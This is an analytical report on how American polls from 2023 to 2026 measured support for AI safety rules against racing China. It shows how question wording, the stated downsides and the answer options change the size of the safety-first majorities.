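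| A formal review, as for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% to 20% | 48 points | 64% to 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Government influence, slower American AI development | 59% to 23% | 36 points | 65% to 18% |
| Shared international safety standards | Foreign influence, China continuing without restrictions | 55% to 26% | 29 points | 49% to 33% |

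The fourth row is directly relevant to Sacks's objection to an "FDA for AI". AIPI's question compared the policy to drug approval, and two-thirds still favored it, including 64% of Republicans. The alternative was for government to rely mostly on companies to test their own models and to step in mainly after problems occurred. Some opponents of an FDA for AI would support stronger oversight than that.

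AIPI's question about safety review and AI opportunity comes closest to the argument over the race. AIPI first told respondents that some executive branch leaders wanted the government to focus on helping American companies "innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors". It then said that some officials had more recently become concerned that releasing the most advanced models without review could create serious national security risks. Respondents chose between avoiding new review requirements so that companies could develop AI quickly, and reviewing models for risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

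Voters preferred the review by 69% to 19%. "Foreign competitors" is vague, though most respondents must have thought of China. The bigger weakness is that AIPI never told them that review might cause the United States to lose its lead. It mentioned competition as something leaders care about, but neither option referred to it. One option listed nuclear attacks among the dangers it would guard against. The words "more recently" may also have suggested that the government was starting to favor safety. A respondent could easily choose the review and assume that America would stay ahead.

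Only one of the June questions, about shared safety standards for the most advanced systems, gave China as a reason to say no. AIPI compared these standards to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety. It told respondents that supporters say the risks "don't stop at national borders" and that coordinating with allies would keep companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. It said opponents argue that such agreements could constrain American development, give foreign governments influence over American companies, and slow progress while "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Overall, 55% of respondents supported the standards, 26% opposed them, and 19% were not sure. Republicans supported them by 49% to 33%, a 16-point lead with a margin of error of about 13 points after accounting for AIPI's weighting.

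The lead dropped from 50 points on the safety-review question to 29 on the shared-standards question. The drop is consistent with the idea that people hesitate over rules that would bind America and leave China free, but the questions also differed in other ways. The first offered two approaches and concerned a domestic review. The second asked respondents to support or oppose a single proposal for an agreement with other governments, and warned that foreigners would gain influence over American companies. AIPI asked the same people both questions, so the drop does not come from a difference in samples, but the effect of China still cannot be separated from the effect of foreign influence.

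Two other results in the survey suggest that China explains only part of the drop. Government testing for national security risks, a domestic proposal whose drawbacks do not include China, had 59% support and 23% opposition, almost the same as the shared standards. The drop was also at least as large among Democrats as among Republicans. Between the two questions, opposition rose by 10 points in each party, while support fell by 19 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans. If the prospect of an unrestricted China had been the main cause, Republicans, who care more about leading the world in AI, should have shifted more than Democrats.

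Americans are also divided on international coordination when the question doesn't mention China. In May, Fox News (2026) asked registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulations with other countries or act independently, and 51% chose coordination and 49% independence. About six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and about six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. Republicans' 49% to 33% support for shared standards is fairly strong compared with that even split.

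Republican voters were much more favorable when the agreement included China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) commissioned Morning Consult to survey 750 Republican voters in May. According to ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), 77% would support Trump negotiating an agreement with China on rules for AI, including 47% strongly, and 9% would oppose it. An agreement that binds China removes the objection that China would carry on without restrictions. Trump's name must have helped as well, and Republicans might have been less supportive of the same talks under a Democratic president. The survey also found that 81% of these voters thought the federal government should be able to delay the release of an AI system if national security experts had determined it posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. Since the experts in that question had already found the danger,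 the result is little evidence of how these voters view routine testing of models that may turn out to be harmless.

AIPI summarizes its survey by saying that oversight wins by at least 5 to 2 however the question is framed. This is true of the eight questions it counts, all of them about domestic oversight. AIPI had a reason to leave out the shared standards, which won by only about 2 to 1, because they are a different kind of policy. But the 5 to 2 result does not show that support survives the argument about China, because none of the eight questions included that argument.

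### A China objection in ten House districts

AIPI had used the China objection against a domestic bill five months earlier, in a survey of 2,830 likely voters from 17 to 21 January with a margin of error of 2.4 points (AI Policy Institute, *Generic Toplines*, 2026). These voters lived in ten House districts that either party could win in November, including seats in Iowa, Pennsylvania, Arizona and New York, so they do not represent the whole country (AI Policy Institute, *New Polling*, 2026).

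The bill would reduce the legal liability of companies that voluntarily tested their most powerful systems before release, and make it easier to sue companies whose systems failed the tests. AIPI told respondents that opponents say this "could slow American AI development and let China get ahead". Voters supported the bill by 58% to 23%, a 35-point lead. Just before that, AIPI had asked about a bill that would require safety tests, and gave slower innovation and government control as the objections. Voters supported that bill by 76% to 10%, a 66-point lead.

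China might account for that fall, but the two bills also differ in what they would do. The one with the China objection would shield some companies from lawsuits. In a separate question, voters in these districts favored holding AI companies legally responsible when people use their models to cause serious harm, by 68% to 15%. Democrats favored this most (74% to 12%), and they were also slightly more opposed to the liability bill than Republicans were (26% to 22%). Worry about China would have made Republicans the more opposed group. Some voters probably opposed the bill because it was too lenient on companies, which would mean the headline results count some supporters of stricter rules as opponents of a safety bill.

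On the broadest question, respondents in the ten districts preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 8%, close to the national figure in June. A February survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races found a similar split of 81% to 6%. Respondents in the districts supported export controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and other adversaries by 50% to 23% in January, compared with 64% to 16% nationally in June on an identically worded question. The 14-point difference in support is far larger than chance would explain. It may reflect something about those districts, or growing worry about powerful models falling into the wrong hands after April, when Anthropic gave only a vetted group of defenders access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software.

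### Old and young voters trade places

In its poll of 15 to 18 May, Fox News also asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should prioritize "protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" or "promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public". Interviewers pressed those who wanted both to pick one. Protecting the public was the choice of 80% of voters, and 19% chose promoting innovation. The poll had a margin of error of 3 points.

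These are the same percentages Fox News found in December, when the question named China. The May question named no country and gave a drawback for each option. The matching totals don't show that naming China makes no difference, because the age groups changed places. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to favor careful development. In May, Fox News (2026) found that 66% of voters under 30 wanted to protect the public, against 88% of those 65 and over. That 22-point gap is too large to be chance, since Fox News publishes results only for groups of at least 100 people, for which the margin of error can reach about 10 points.

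Questions about China had also moved older voters much further than the youngest in the May 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project. In April 2026, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that voters 65 and over thought AI did more harm than good in every area the pollsters asked about except American competitiveness with other countries. Older Americans are the most wary of AI, but pollsters who mention China bring up the one benefit they see in it, which is their best reason to choose speed.

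Another possible explanation is that the safety-first answer in May meant accepting slower innovation to protect the public, while the one in December did not. Younger people may mind slower innovation more because they use AI more. AIPI's June survey is consistent with this, since only 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required government review of models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. That question did not mention a rival either. Both explanations could be right, and both would lower the December figure for older voters relative to younger ones.

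Voters of all parties gave similar answers in May, with 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans choosing to protect the public. A few may already have had China in mind, because Fox News had asked earlier in the interview about Trump's recent summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. On that question, 52% thought Xi had got more of what he wanted, while 46% said Trump had.

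### How much Americans care about leading

The warning about a Chinese lead can change someone's answer only if they care which country leads. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 43% of adults called American leadership extremely or very important. The share was higher among men than women (50% to 36%) and among people with a bachelor's degree than those without one (50% to 39%).

Support for regulation seems more intense. In the May Fox News poll, 78% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. The comparison with Pew is loose, because Fox asked about urgency and Pew about importance, and Pew interviewed all adults, but the gap is wide.

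The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, made a similar comparison within a single survey. In the Semafor article *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reports that more respondents supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than believed it was important for America to lead China in technology. Despite the headline, respondents did not have to choose between guardrails and beating China. The campaign represents actors, musicians and writers, who would gain from stronger copyright rules, and it presented the results as proof that the issue can influence votes. Its survey supports the narrower point that leading China is a less popular cause than politicians imply in their speeches.

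Many voters also doubt that AI makes the country stronger. In the April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 38% thought AI helps American competitiveness with other countries, 32% thought it hurts, and 29% saw no difference. Competitiveness was the only area in the poll where more people thought AI helps than hurts. Voters who don't expect AI to make the country more competitive have little reason to give up safety rules for a lead in AI.

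Others may think the United States has already lost its lead. In Pew's survey, 43% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, compared with 30% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. Yet Democrats cared less about leading. Women were also more likely than men to think China was ahead (41% to 31%) and less likely to put great weight on American leadership. This pattern fits better with the idea that people who think China is ahead see little to lose by choosing safety than with the idea that they are alarmed and eager to catch up, though averages for large groups can't show how any individual connects the two opinions. Pew finished its interviews on 28 June, before Sacks and others began citing Kimi K3 in July as evidence that regulation was too costly, so the figures do not reflect any alarm that followed.

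## September to December 2026: polls during the argument over a pause

In the second week of September 2026, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run two of Anthropic's rivals, endorsed the call, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Trump opposed a slowdown, saying it would give China an advantage. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that he also dismissed concerns about AI's dangers as "a hoax". On 15 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a far-right former adviser to Trump, headlined a forum in Washington that called for stronger controls.

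Many respondents to earlier polls probably first heard the argument about China from the pollster. By mid-September, anyone who followed the news had heard the president make that argument and company leaders argue for slowing down anyway. Five national polls asked about safety or the pace of AI that month, when alarm was unusually high.

### Politico's question about a pause

Public First interviewed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. One question offered a choice between pausing and continuing AI development. The case for a pause was that AI is already advanced enough and that pausing would reduce the risks, while the case for continuing was the potential benefits of more powerful models. Blaze News (2026) gives the results for the whole sample and for 2024 Trump and Harris voters, whom it calls "right" and "left".

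| Group | Pause | Continue | Don't know | Lead | Share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 48% | 31% | 22% | 17 points | 61% |
| Trump voters | 44% | 40% | 16% | 4 points | 52% |
| Harris voters | 58% | 28% | 13% | 30 points | 67% |

The lead among Trump voters could easily be due to chance. Even if the sample included 800 of them, the margin of error on the lead would be more than 6 points. The share of "don't know" answers is higher in the whole sample than among either candidate's voters, so people who voted for neither candidate, or did not vote, must have answered "don't know" much more often.

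According to paraphrases in news reports, neither answer mentioned China, and the only stated drawback of a pause was losing the benefits of better AI. The paraphrases also don't make clear who would pause. Public First asked the same question in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, and few Spaniards can have been thinking of a pause only in Spain. Many Americans may also have imagined a pause that included China, which would let the United States keep its lead. The 48% is therefore weak evidence of support for an American pause while Chinese companies continue.

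The other five countries are a useful comparison because their politicians talk much less about beating China. Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that in each of the six countries between 45.1% and 50.8% of people wanted a pause and between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted development to continue. The United States was in the middle of the range on pausing and at or close to the bottom on continuing. Without any mention of a rival, Americans were no keener to continue than Europeans or Canadians were. The two sides of politics were further apart in the United States than in the other countries.

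Public First also asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. In the American sample, 17% thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, and 22% a very small risk or none. Since 63% in total saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause, at least 15% of adults saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Some of them may have thought a pause would not work. Others may have regarded the industry's warnings as a marketing stunt, as 26% did according to Landymore, although it would be odd to hold that view and also see a moderate risk of extinction.

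### Politico's question about falling behind

Another question in the same poll asked about the drawback Trump had raised. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that Americans are "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. According to Irtafax, nearly half of Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if keeping its advantage meant taking risks. Neither account gives more exact figures, so "split" could mean a tie or a gap of several points either way. Politico's summary names China among the countries people want to stay ahead of, but the question may have referred only to other countries.

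The same people had preferred a pause by 17 points. Slowing down is a milder policy than pausing, so the change should have made the safety-first answer more popular. The competition-first answer also became less attractive, because it now involved taking risks. Support for caution nevertheless fell to about half of those with a view, if "split" means close to a tie. The prospect of falling behind probably accounts for most of the drop, which might have been larger without the other two changes. Unlike America's New Majority Project in May 2024, Politico did not ask the same question twice, so its poll measures the effect less exactly. But its respondents had less reason to guess that the pollster wanted them to change their minds.

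Only 40% of Trump voters wanted AI development to continue, while nearly half were unwilling to fall behind China, so some of that second group must have wanted a pause or been unsure about one. These views are consistent for anyone who would accept a pause that also bound China. In May 2026, most Republican voters had said they would support Trump negotiating AI rules with China.

When Public First asked Trump voters a similar question in the spring, MAGA voters split evenly and the others put safety first. The "nearly half" against falling behind in September looks like a small move toward competition, which Trump's rejection of a slowdown a few days earlier could have caused. But the downside stated in the spring question was milder, which could also explain the difference.

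### Slower than now, faster than China

YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September, immediately after the Politico poll. The margin of error was 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development, that very few want to stop it completely, and that most think the United States must develop AI faster than China. The article gives no percentages for these results.

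Quinnipiac asked a similar pair of questions a week later. In its poll, 77% of adults wanted American companies to slow down or stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 69% called it important to keep competing with China. Because those shares add up to 146%, at least 46% of adults must have given both answers.

People can consistently want American AI development to be slower than it is now but faster than China's, because a country with a large lead can slow down and stay ahead. But Pew Research Center had found in June that few Americans believe the United States is ahead, so most people who hold both views must have some other reason.

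Some of them may expect China to slow down as well, through an agreement or restrictions on the chips it can buy. Others may want companies to take more care with the most dangerous systems and move quickly on the useful ones. CBS News reports that Americans expect AI to produce medical and scientific breakthroughs, which gives them a reason to want speed. And some people probably agreed that AI was moving too fast and, a few minutes later, that the country had to beat China, without considering how the two answers fit together.

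CBS News connects the results differently, saying that very few people want AI stopped completely because they hope for discoveries and see a need to compete. On this reading, people see competition with China as a reason not to stop AI altogether, but not as a reason to keep up the current speed. Trump and Sacks need people to see it as a reason to keep up the speed too, because the rules they oppose would delay AI, not end it.

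Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use models to harm others. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about harm by humans using AI and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears misuse by humans may well be thinking of foreign governments, and would then see staying ahead of China as a way to be safe.

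### How many people want AI to stop

In polls taken within two weeks of one another, Politico found 48% for a pause, Quinnipiac found 30% for stopping and CBS News found "very few" for stopping. The results differ mainly because the pollsters offered different answer choices.

Quinnipiac interviewed adults from 24 to 27 September and asked which of four things AI companies in the United States should do: stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated (30%), slow down for the same purpose (47%), keep to the current pace (14%) or go faster (5%). AP-NORC was interviewing on the same days and finished on 28 September. It asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace.

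| Poll, September 2026 | Stop or pause | Slower, or "too fast" | Current pace | Faster, or "too slow" | Lead for stopping or slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 | 48% | Not offered | 31% ("continue") | Not offered | 17 points |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 | 30% | 47% | 14% | 5% | 58 points |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 | Not offered | 64% | 27% | 8% | 29 points |

Politico's poll did not offer a slower pace, so people who wanted one had to choose between pausing, continuing and "don't know". If opinion did not change between the two polls, well under half of the people who would have chosen "slow down" in Quinnipiac's poll picked the pause in Politico's, and the rest picked "continue" or "don't know". A campaigner can correctly cite Politico's poll to say that half of Americans want a pause, but fewer than a third wanted to stop when Quinnipiac also offered a slower pace. The very small group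 who chose to stop AI in the CBS News poll had to choose stopping it "completely", while Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to stop for a time.

The gap between Quinnipiac and AP-NORC is more surprising, because both polled American adults in the same few days. Quinnipiac found that 77% wanted to stop or slow AI, while AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was moving too fast. The polls had margins of error of 3.5 and 2.9 points, which gives a margin of about 4.5 points for the difference, so chance cannot explain a gap of 13. Quinnipiac's question mentioned the need to evaluate safety, and two of its four answers were cautious. AP-NORC asked only how fast AI was moving. Neither question mentioned a rival or a drawback to slowing down. Mentioning safety checks seems able to add more than ten points to the share who want AI to slow down.

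*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. This gap was larger than the one Politico found between Trump and Harris voters on a pause. The CBS News poll found that views did not closely follow partisanship or age.

AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI than people of 60 and over. The Fox News poll of December 2025 showed the same pattern, but the one in May 2026 showed the reverse. A mention of China cannot fully explain these age differences, because AP-NORC's question about speed apparently did not mention a rival. The result fits better with the other explanation, that young people are less cautious when caution means slower innovation. But in May 2024 young voters were the least keen on limits even when the question mentioned no drawback, so they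 may also have become warier since then.

### Quinnipiac on safety and innovation

*미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, a Korean article by 최 based on a Bloomberg report, gives Quinnipiac's sample as 1,202 adults and its margin of error as 3.5 points. That margin evidently allows for weighting, unlike the 2.2 points Public First reported for Politico.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% said safety should come first. El Balad's Arabic article *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes the alternative as staying at the front of the innovation race, and 최 describes it as the pursuit of innovation. Both articles separately report that 69% called competing with China important. The safety question therefore probably did not name China, although "race" would have reminded some people of it. Neither article mentions any drawback of putting safety first.

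The two shares, 81% and 69%, add up to 150%, so at least half of all adults must have both put safety ahead of innovation and called competing with China important. Gallup found the same combination in 2025. 최 notes that Trump's administration treats the race with China as a reason to expand the AI industry. Most Americans accept that the race matters, but a large share of them still put safety first.

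Quinnipiac mentioned a drawback in only one of its published questions about rules. It asked whether people supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% did, while 9% were opposed. Gallup mentioned the same drawback in 2025 and found that 80% favored keeping the rules. Support does not seem to have weakened since then, but the polls differ too much to show whether it has grown, because Quinnipiac asked people to support or oppose one proposal and Gallup asked them to choose between two. Quinnipiac also left out the argument about China that opponents of standards would have made that month.

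Public distrust of the industry may explain much of the support for standards. In the same poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. People with so little trust in companies would not easily accept companies testing their own products, even to save time in a race.

Quinnipiac's September poll repeated some questions from one it published on 30 March, so the results can show whether the alarm of September changed opinion. In September 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% thought the reverse. Quinnipiac calls this little changed since March, so the warnings about extinction do not seem to have made people expect more harm to themselves. Opposition to a new data center in the community rose from 65% to 72%. Data centers use a lot of electricity and water, and an Associated Press poll published on 16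 September found about 60% in favor of limits on new ones, according to Common Dreams. Some of the people who told pollsters that AI should go slower were probably thinking about their electricity bills, which a lead over China would not reduce.

### Rating the goals one at a time

AP-NORC asked a probability sample of Americans to rate the importance of several goals for the government's approach to AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many gave those ratings to protecting American workers. Most also rated growing the economy and minimizing environmental harm that highly. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with countries like China.

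Competing with China ranked at or near the bottom of the goals in the report, at least 30 points below human control. Labow, who calls the China goal "competition with other countries", adds that Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control, protecting workers and innovation, but that Republicans considered competition more important than Democrats did.

AP-NORC's figure is lower than Quinnipiac's 69% mostly because the two polls counted answers differently. Quinnipiac reported 91% for the importance of guardrails by adding "very important" (74%) to "somewhat important" (17%), and it probably counted the answers about China in the same way. AP-NORC's figure leaves out people who call the goal only somewhat important. Pew Research Center's June figure for American leadership in AI depended just as heavily on whether "somewhat important" was included. All three polls suggest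 that somewhat less than half of Americans care a great deal about the race with China, and that another quarter to a third care a little.

People who care only a little about the race with China might still change their answer if a pollster told them that safety rules would give China the lead, but they probably do not think about the race unless someone brings it up. A science teacher in Utah whom the Associated Press interviewed for its article rejected the argument, which she summed up as "they're doing it, so we have to do it". She could not see why competition should make Americans less humane.

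### Safety or innovation, with nothing else in the question

*Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page document, reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, with a margin of error of 4 points. The poll asked the shortest question of the month, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Of the respondents, 76% chose safety, 12% chose innovation and 11% were not sure. Safety led by 80% to 10% among Democrats, 73% to 18% among Republicans and 77% to 10% among independents.

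The document lists no sponsor. Its description of the sample is nearly identical to the one in AIPI's June 2026 toplines, including the same number of voters. AIPI is therefore a plausible sponsor, but another client of the same polling firm could have received the same standard text. If AIPI commissioned the poll, an advocate of caution paid for it. The question's wording is still even-handed, since it includes no arguments or examples of disasters.

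The question does not mention China or any drawback to choosing safety, so it measures only which of two words people like better in connection with AI. The 64-point lead is therefore not comparable with Politico's result on falling behind, even though the interviews took place in the same week.

After voters gave their own priority, the poll asked what they thought Trump's was, and 55% said innovation, 13% said safety, and 32% were unsure. Among Republicans, 73% put safety first themselves, but only 28% thought that Trump did. At least 45% of Republicans must therefore have preferred safety without believing that Trump shared their priority. Only 18% of Republicans disapproved of how he was handling AI, while 40% approved and 42% were unsure. Many Republican voters evidently disagree with Trump about AI, or think they do, without disapproving of how he is handling it.

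Among all voters, 19% approved of his handling of AI and 52% disapproved. About a week later, AP-NORC found 31% approval and 67% disapproval. Most of the difference comes from the 29% who chose "not sure" in the first poll, which hardly anyone chose in the second. Among people who took a side, approval was 27% in the first poll and 32% in the second. The main advocate of the argument about China is thus unpopular on AI, but people who disapprove of him may still accept the argument. Democrats had little advantage in the AP-NORC poll, where 23% trusted them more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

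### After the agreement at the White House

On 29 September, the day after AP-NORC's last interviews, Trump had lunch with about twenty technology executives and announced an agreement on voluntary safety measures. According to El Balad, companies would have independent bodies evaluate their models and would meet regularly to agree on best practice, and there would be no new binding federal rules. 최 calls this self-regulation instead of legal regulation.

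Quinnipiac published its poll the next day, and news reports contrasted the 86% who supported independent standards with the president's approach. The comparison is only partly fair, because Quinnipiac finished interviewing two days before the agreement, so respondents could not have been judging it. The agreement includes independent evaluation, which is close to what they supported. But the question was about "requiring" companies to meet standards, and companies can abandon a voluntary measure when it becomes inconvenient. Few people trust the leaders of AI companies, so most would probably want more than a promise, but Quinnipiac did not ask.

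The agreement also weakened the assumption behind many of the forced-choice questions, that one side favors safety and the other speed, because Trump could now say he was for both. To test his position, a pollster would have to ask whether people prefer voluntary measures that keep American companies moving or binding rules that might let China catch up. No pollster appears to have published such a question between the agreement and early December, or to have repeated any of the September questions after the November elections.

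## Why the majority for safety is larger in some polls than in others

These are ten forced-choice questions from 2023 to 2026, starting with the largest lead for the safety-first answer.

| Date, pollster, population | China named? | Stated cost | What the safety-first answer asks for | Safety-first | Competition-first | Not sure | Lead | Share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
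| July 2023, AIPI, voters | No | None | Going "slowly and deliberately" | 82% | 8% | 10% | 74 | 91% |
| April–May 2025, Gallup, adults | No | Slower development | Keeping safety and data rules | 80% | 9% | 11% | 71 | 90% |
| September 2026, unnamed sponsor, likely voters | No | None | "Safety" as the priority | 76% | 12% | 11% | 64 | 86% |
| December 2025, Fox News, registered voters | Yes, as a reason for speed | None | Careful development | 80% | 19% | Not offered | 61 | 81% |
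| March 2025, Change Research, registered voters | No | Slower innovation, less competitive companies | Strict rules | 62% | 20% | 18% | 42 | 76% |
| June 2024, AIPI, voters | Yes, as the rival to outpace | None | Stopping every country from building powerful AI | 50% | 23% | 27% | 27 | 68% |
| March 2023, Data for Progress, likely voters | No | Lost growth and international competitiveness | Slowing AI progress | 56% | 35% | 9% | 21 | 62% |
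| September 2026, Politico, adults | No | Lost benefits of better AI | A pause | 48% | 31% | 22% | 17 | 61% |
| March 2026, RMG Research, registered voters | Yes, as the cost | China "might" take the lead | Strict regulation | 43% | 33% | 23% | 10 | 57% |
| May 2024, Public First, adults | Yes, as the cost | Slower pace, China takes the lead | Responsible development | 35% | 43% | 22% | −8 | 45% |

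Where a pollster published no "not sure" figure, the column shows the percentage remaining after the other two answers. The 2023 results come from AI Impacts, and Politico's come from TheBlaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Two relevant questions from 2026 are missing because Swartz gives no percentages for Change Research's question about ceding the lead to China, and news reports describe Americans only as "split" on Politico's question about falling behind.

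Almost every row differs from the next in several columns at once, and ten rows are too few for a statistical model to separate their effects. Comparing rows that are alike in most columns can still rule out some explanations.

### What people give up, and what they ask for

In the table, the lead for safety varies more closely with the stated downside of choosing safety than with any other feature. For the four largest leads, all above 60 points, pollsters mentioned either no downside or only slower development. Safety led by 42 and 21 points when the downside was lost competitiveness. When it was China being ahead, safety led by 10 points in one case and trailed by 8 in the other.

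The most useful comparison is between Fox News in December 2025 and Public First in May 2024. Both named China, and both offered a mild safety-first answer. Fox News mentioned no downside to that answer, and safety led by 61 points. Public First told people that choosing safety would let China take the lead, and safety trailed by 8. Public First also described the competition-first answer attractively, as staying "at the technological frontier", and let people say they did not know. Those last two differences alone are unlikely to explain the 69-point gap between the polls.

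The size of the majority for safety seems to depend much less on whether a question names China than on whether it says safety would let China get ahead. The Fox News poll that named China found a margin close to the 64 points in *Trump and AI*, where voters chose between safety and innovation. Fox News also found 80% to 19% for safety in May 2026, when its question left out China and gave slower innovation as the trade-off.

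In 2023, according to AI Impacts, Ipsos found that 75% thought "unchecked development of AI" was a bigger risk than government regulation that slows development, which 21% chose. RMG Research also asked about the bigger risk in 2026, but it gave a possible Chinese lead as the danger of regulation, and the safety side led by 10 points instead of 54. The mention of China isn't the only difference between the polls. RMG described the opposite risk as "limited government regulation", which sounds much less alarming than "unchecked development", and the polls were almost three years apart.

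Two rows do not fit the order by stated downside. AIPI's June 2024 question mentioned no downside to safety, and Politico's mentioned only the lost benefits of better AI, yet safety led by just 27 and 17 points. Both polls had a drastic safety-first answer, either a pause or a plan to stop every country, including the US, from building powerful systems. Many people who want caution do not want to stop, as AIPI found in July 2023, when 82% of one sample wanted to go slowly but only 49% supported a legally enforced pause.

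Support for a pause also depends on its terms. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, compared with 48% in Politico's poll. Part of the gap may be because a pause with a condition for ending it sounds less like giving up AI.

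For the other polls in the table, the effect of the stated downside can't be separated from the effect of how strong a policy the question proposed. Data for Progress and Change Research both named lost competitiveness as the downside, but the lead for safety was twice as large in the Change Research poll. Data for Progress asked about slowing AI down, while Change Research asked about strict rules. The polls were also two years apart and used different samples, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

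Milder objections have little effect when the policy stays the same. In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked the same voters about government review of advanced models in three ways:

- Voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, with no arguments for either side.
- They supported a formal review process by 65% to 19% after reading that it could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control.
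- They preferred a formal review, as for new drugs, to light-touch oversight by 68% to 20%.

People who have just answered one of these questions will tend to answer the next consistently, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be across separate samples. Still, it suggests that mentioning bureaucracy and slower innovation, the objections pollsters use most often, reduces support for the safety-first answer by only a few points. Mentioning a Chinese lead appears to reduce it far more.

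### What stands on the other side

In a two-option poll, an option looks more popular when the alternative is unappealing. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked about banning local data centers, keeping the wording of the ban the same but changing the alternative. When the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, the ban won 57% to 21%. When the alternative was a data center whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails, including job protections, the ban lost 38% to 47%. The institute similarly interprets its results on a ban on more powerful AI more as a rejection of the unregulated alternative than as a call for prohibition.

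A poll answer that favors competing with China will get less support if it requires giving up safety rules, as Gallup's does, than if it merely puts speed ahead of them. Few politicians who cite China propose having no safeguards, so a poll that makes "no regulation" the alternative overstates how many voters reject their position.

Flattering words such as "careful", "deliberately" and "frontier" have a similar effect. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios and Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress is slower, and 23% preferred rapid progress. Hardly anyone wants a company to get AI wrong, so if the poll used wording close to this, the 77% includes people who expect products to work, whatever they think of regulation.

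Journalists can add a comparison with China that the pollster's question left out. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* presents AIPI's June 2024 poll as showing that voters prefer caution to racing China, but its evidence is the 75% from the question that didn't mention China.

The effect of loaded wording is hard to measure from the table because it tends to accompany the other features. The pollsters with the largest and smallest leads, AIPI and Public First, each worked for an organization with a position on AI policy, and the results matched what the organization would have hoped for. But Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is concerned with winning technological competition, and its poll had the second-largest safety-first lead in the table.

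### People without an opinion

In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser systematically tested how question wording affects answers. They gave different versions of the same question to random halves or thirds of national samples, so any difference in answers beyond chance had to come from the wording.

One of their experiments was about the causes of crime. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions. In another group, 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame. When a third group had to choose between the two, 46% blamed individuals and 54% social conditions. Some people will agree with almost any reasonable statement, and a forced choice removes most of that tendency. This is a reason to trust the forced-choice questions in the table more than the agreement questions that campaigners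 like to quote. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can show they can control them. Respondents read no opposing argument to either statement.

Schuman and Presser also compared questions with and without an explicit "no opinion" option. Offering one often raised the share without an opinion by 20 points or more, but the balance among everyone else usually changed little. If this holds for AI, the percentage choosing safety among people who picked a side is a fair way to compare polls that treat undecided people differently. The ten questions rank in the same order by that percentage as by safety's lead. The treatment of undecided people therefore cannot explain why some polls find large majorities and others a near tie.

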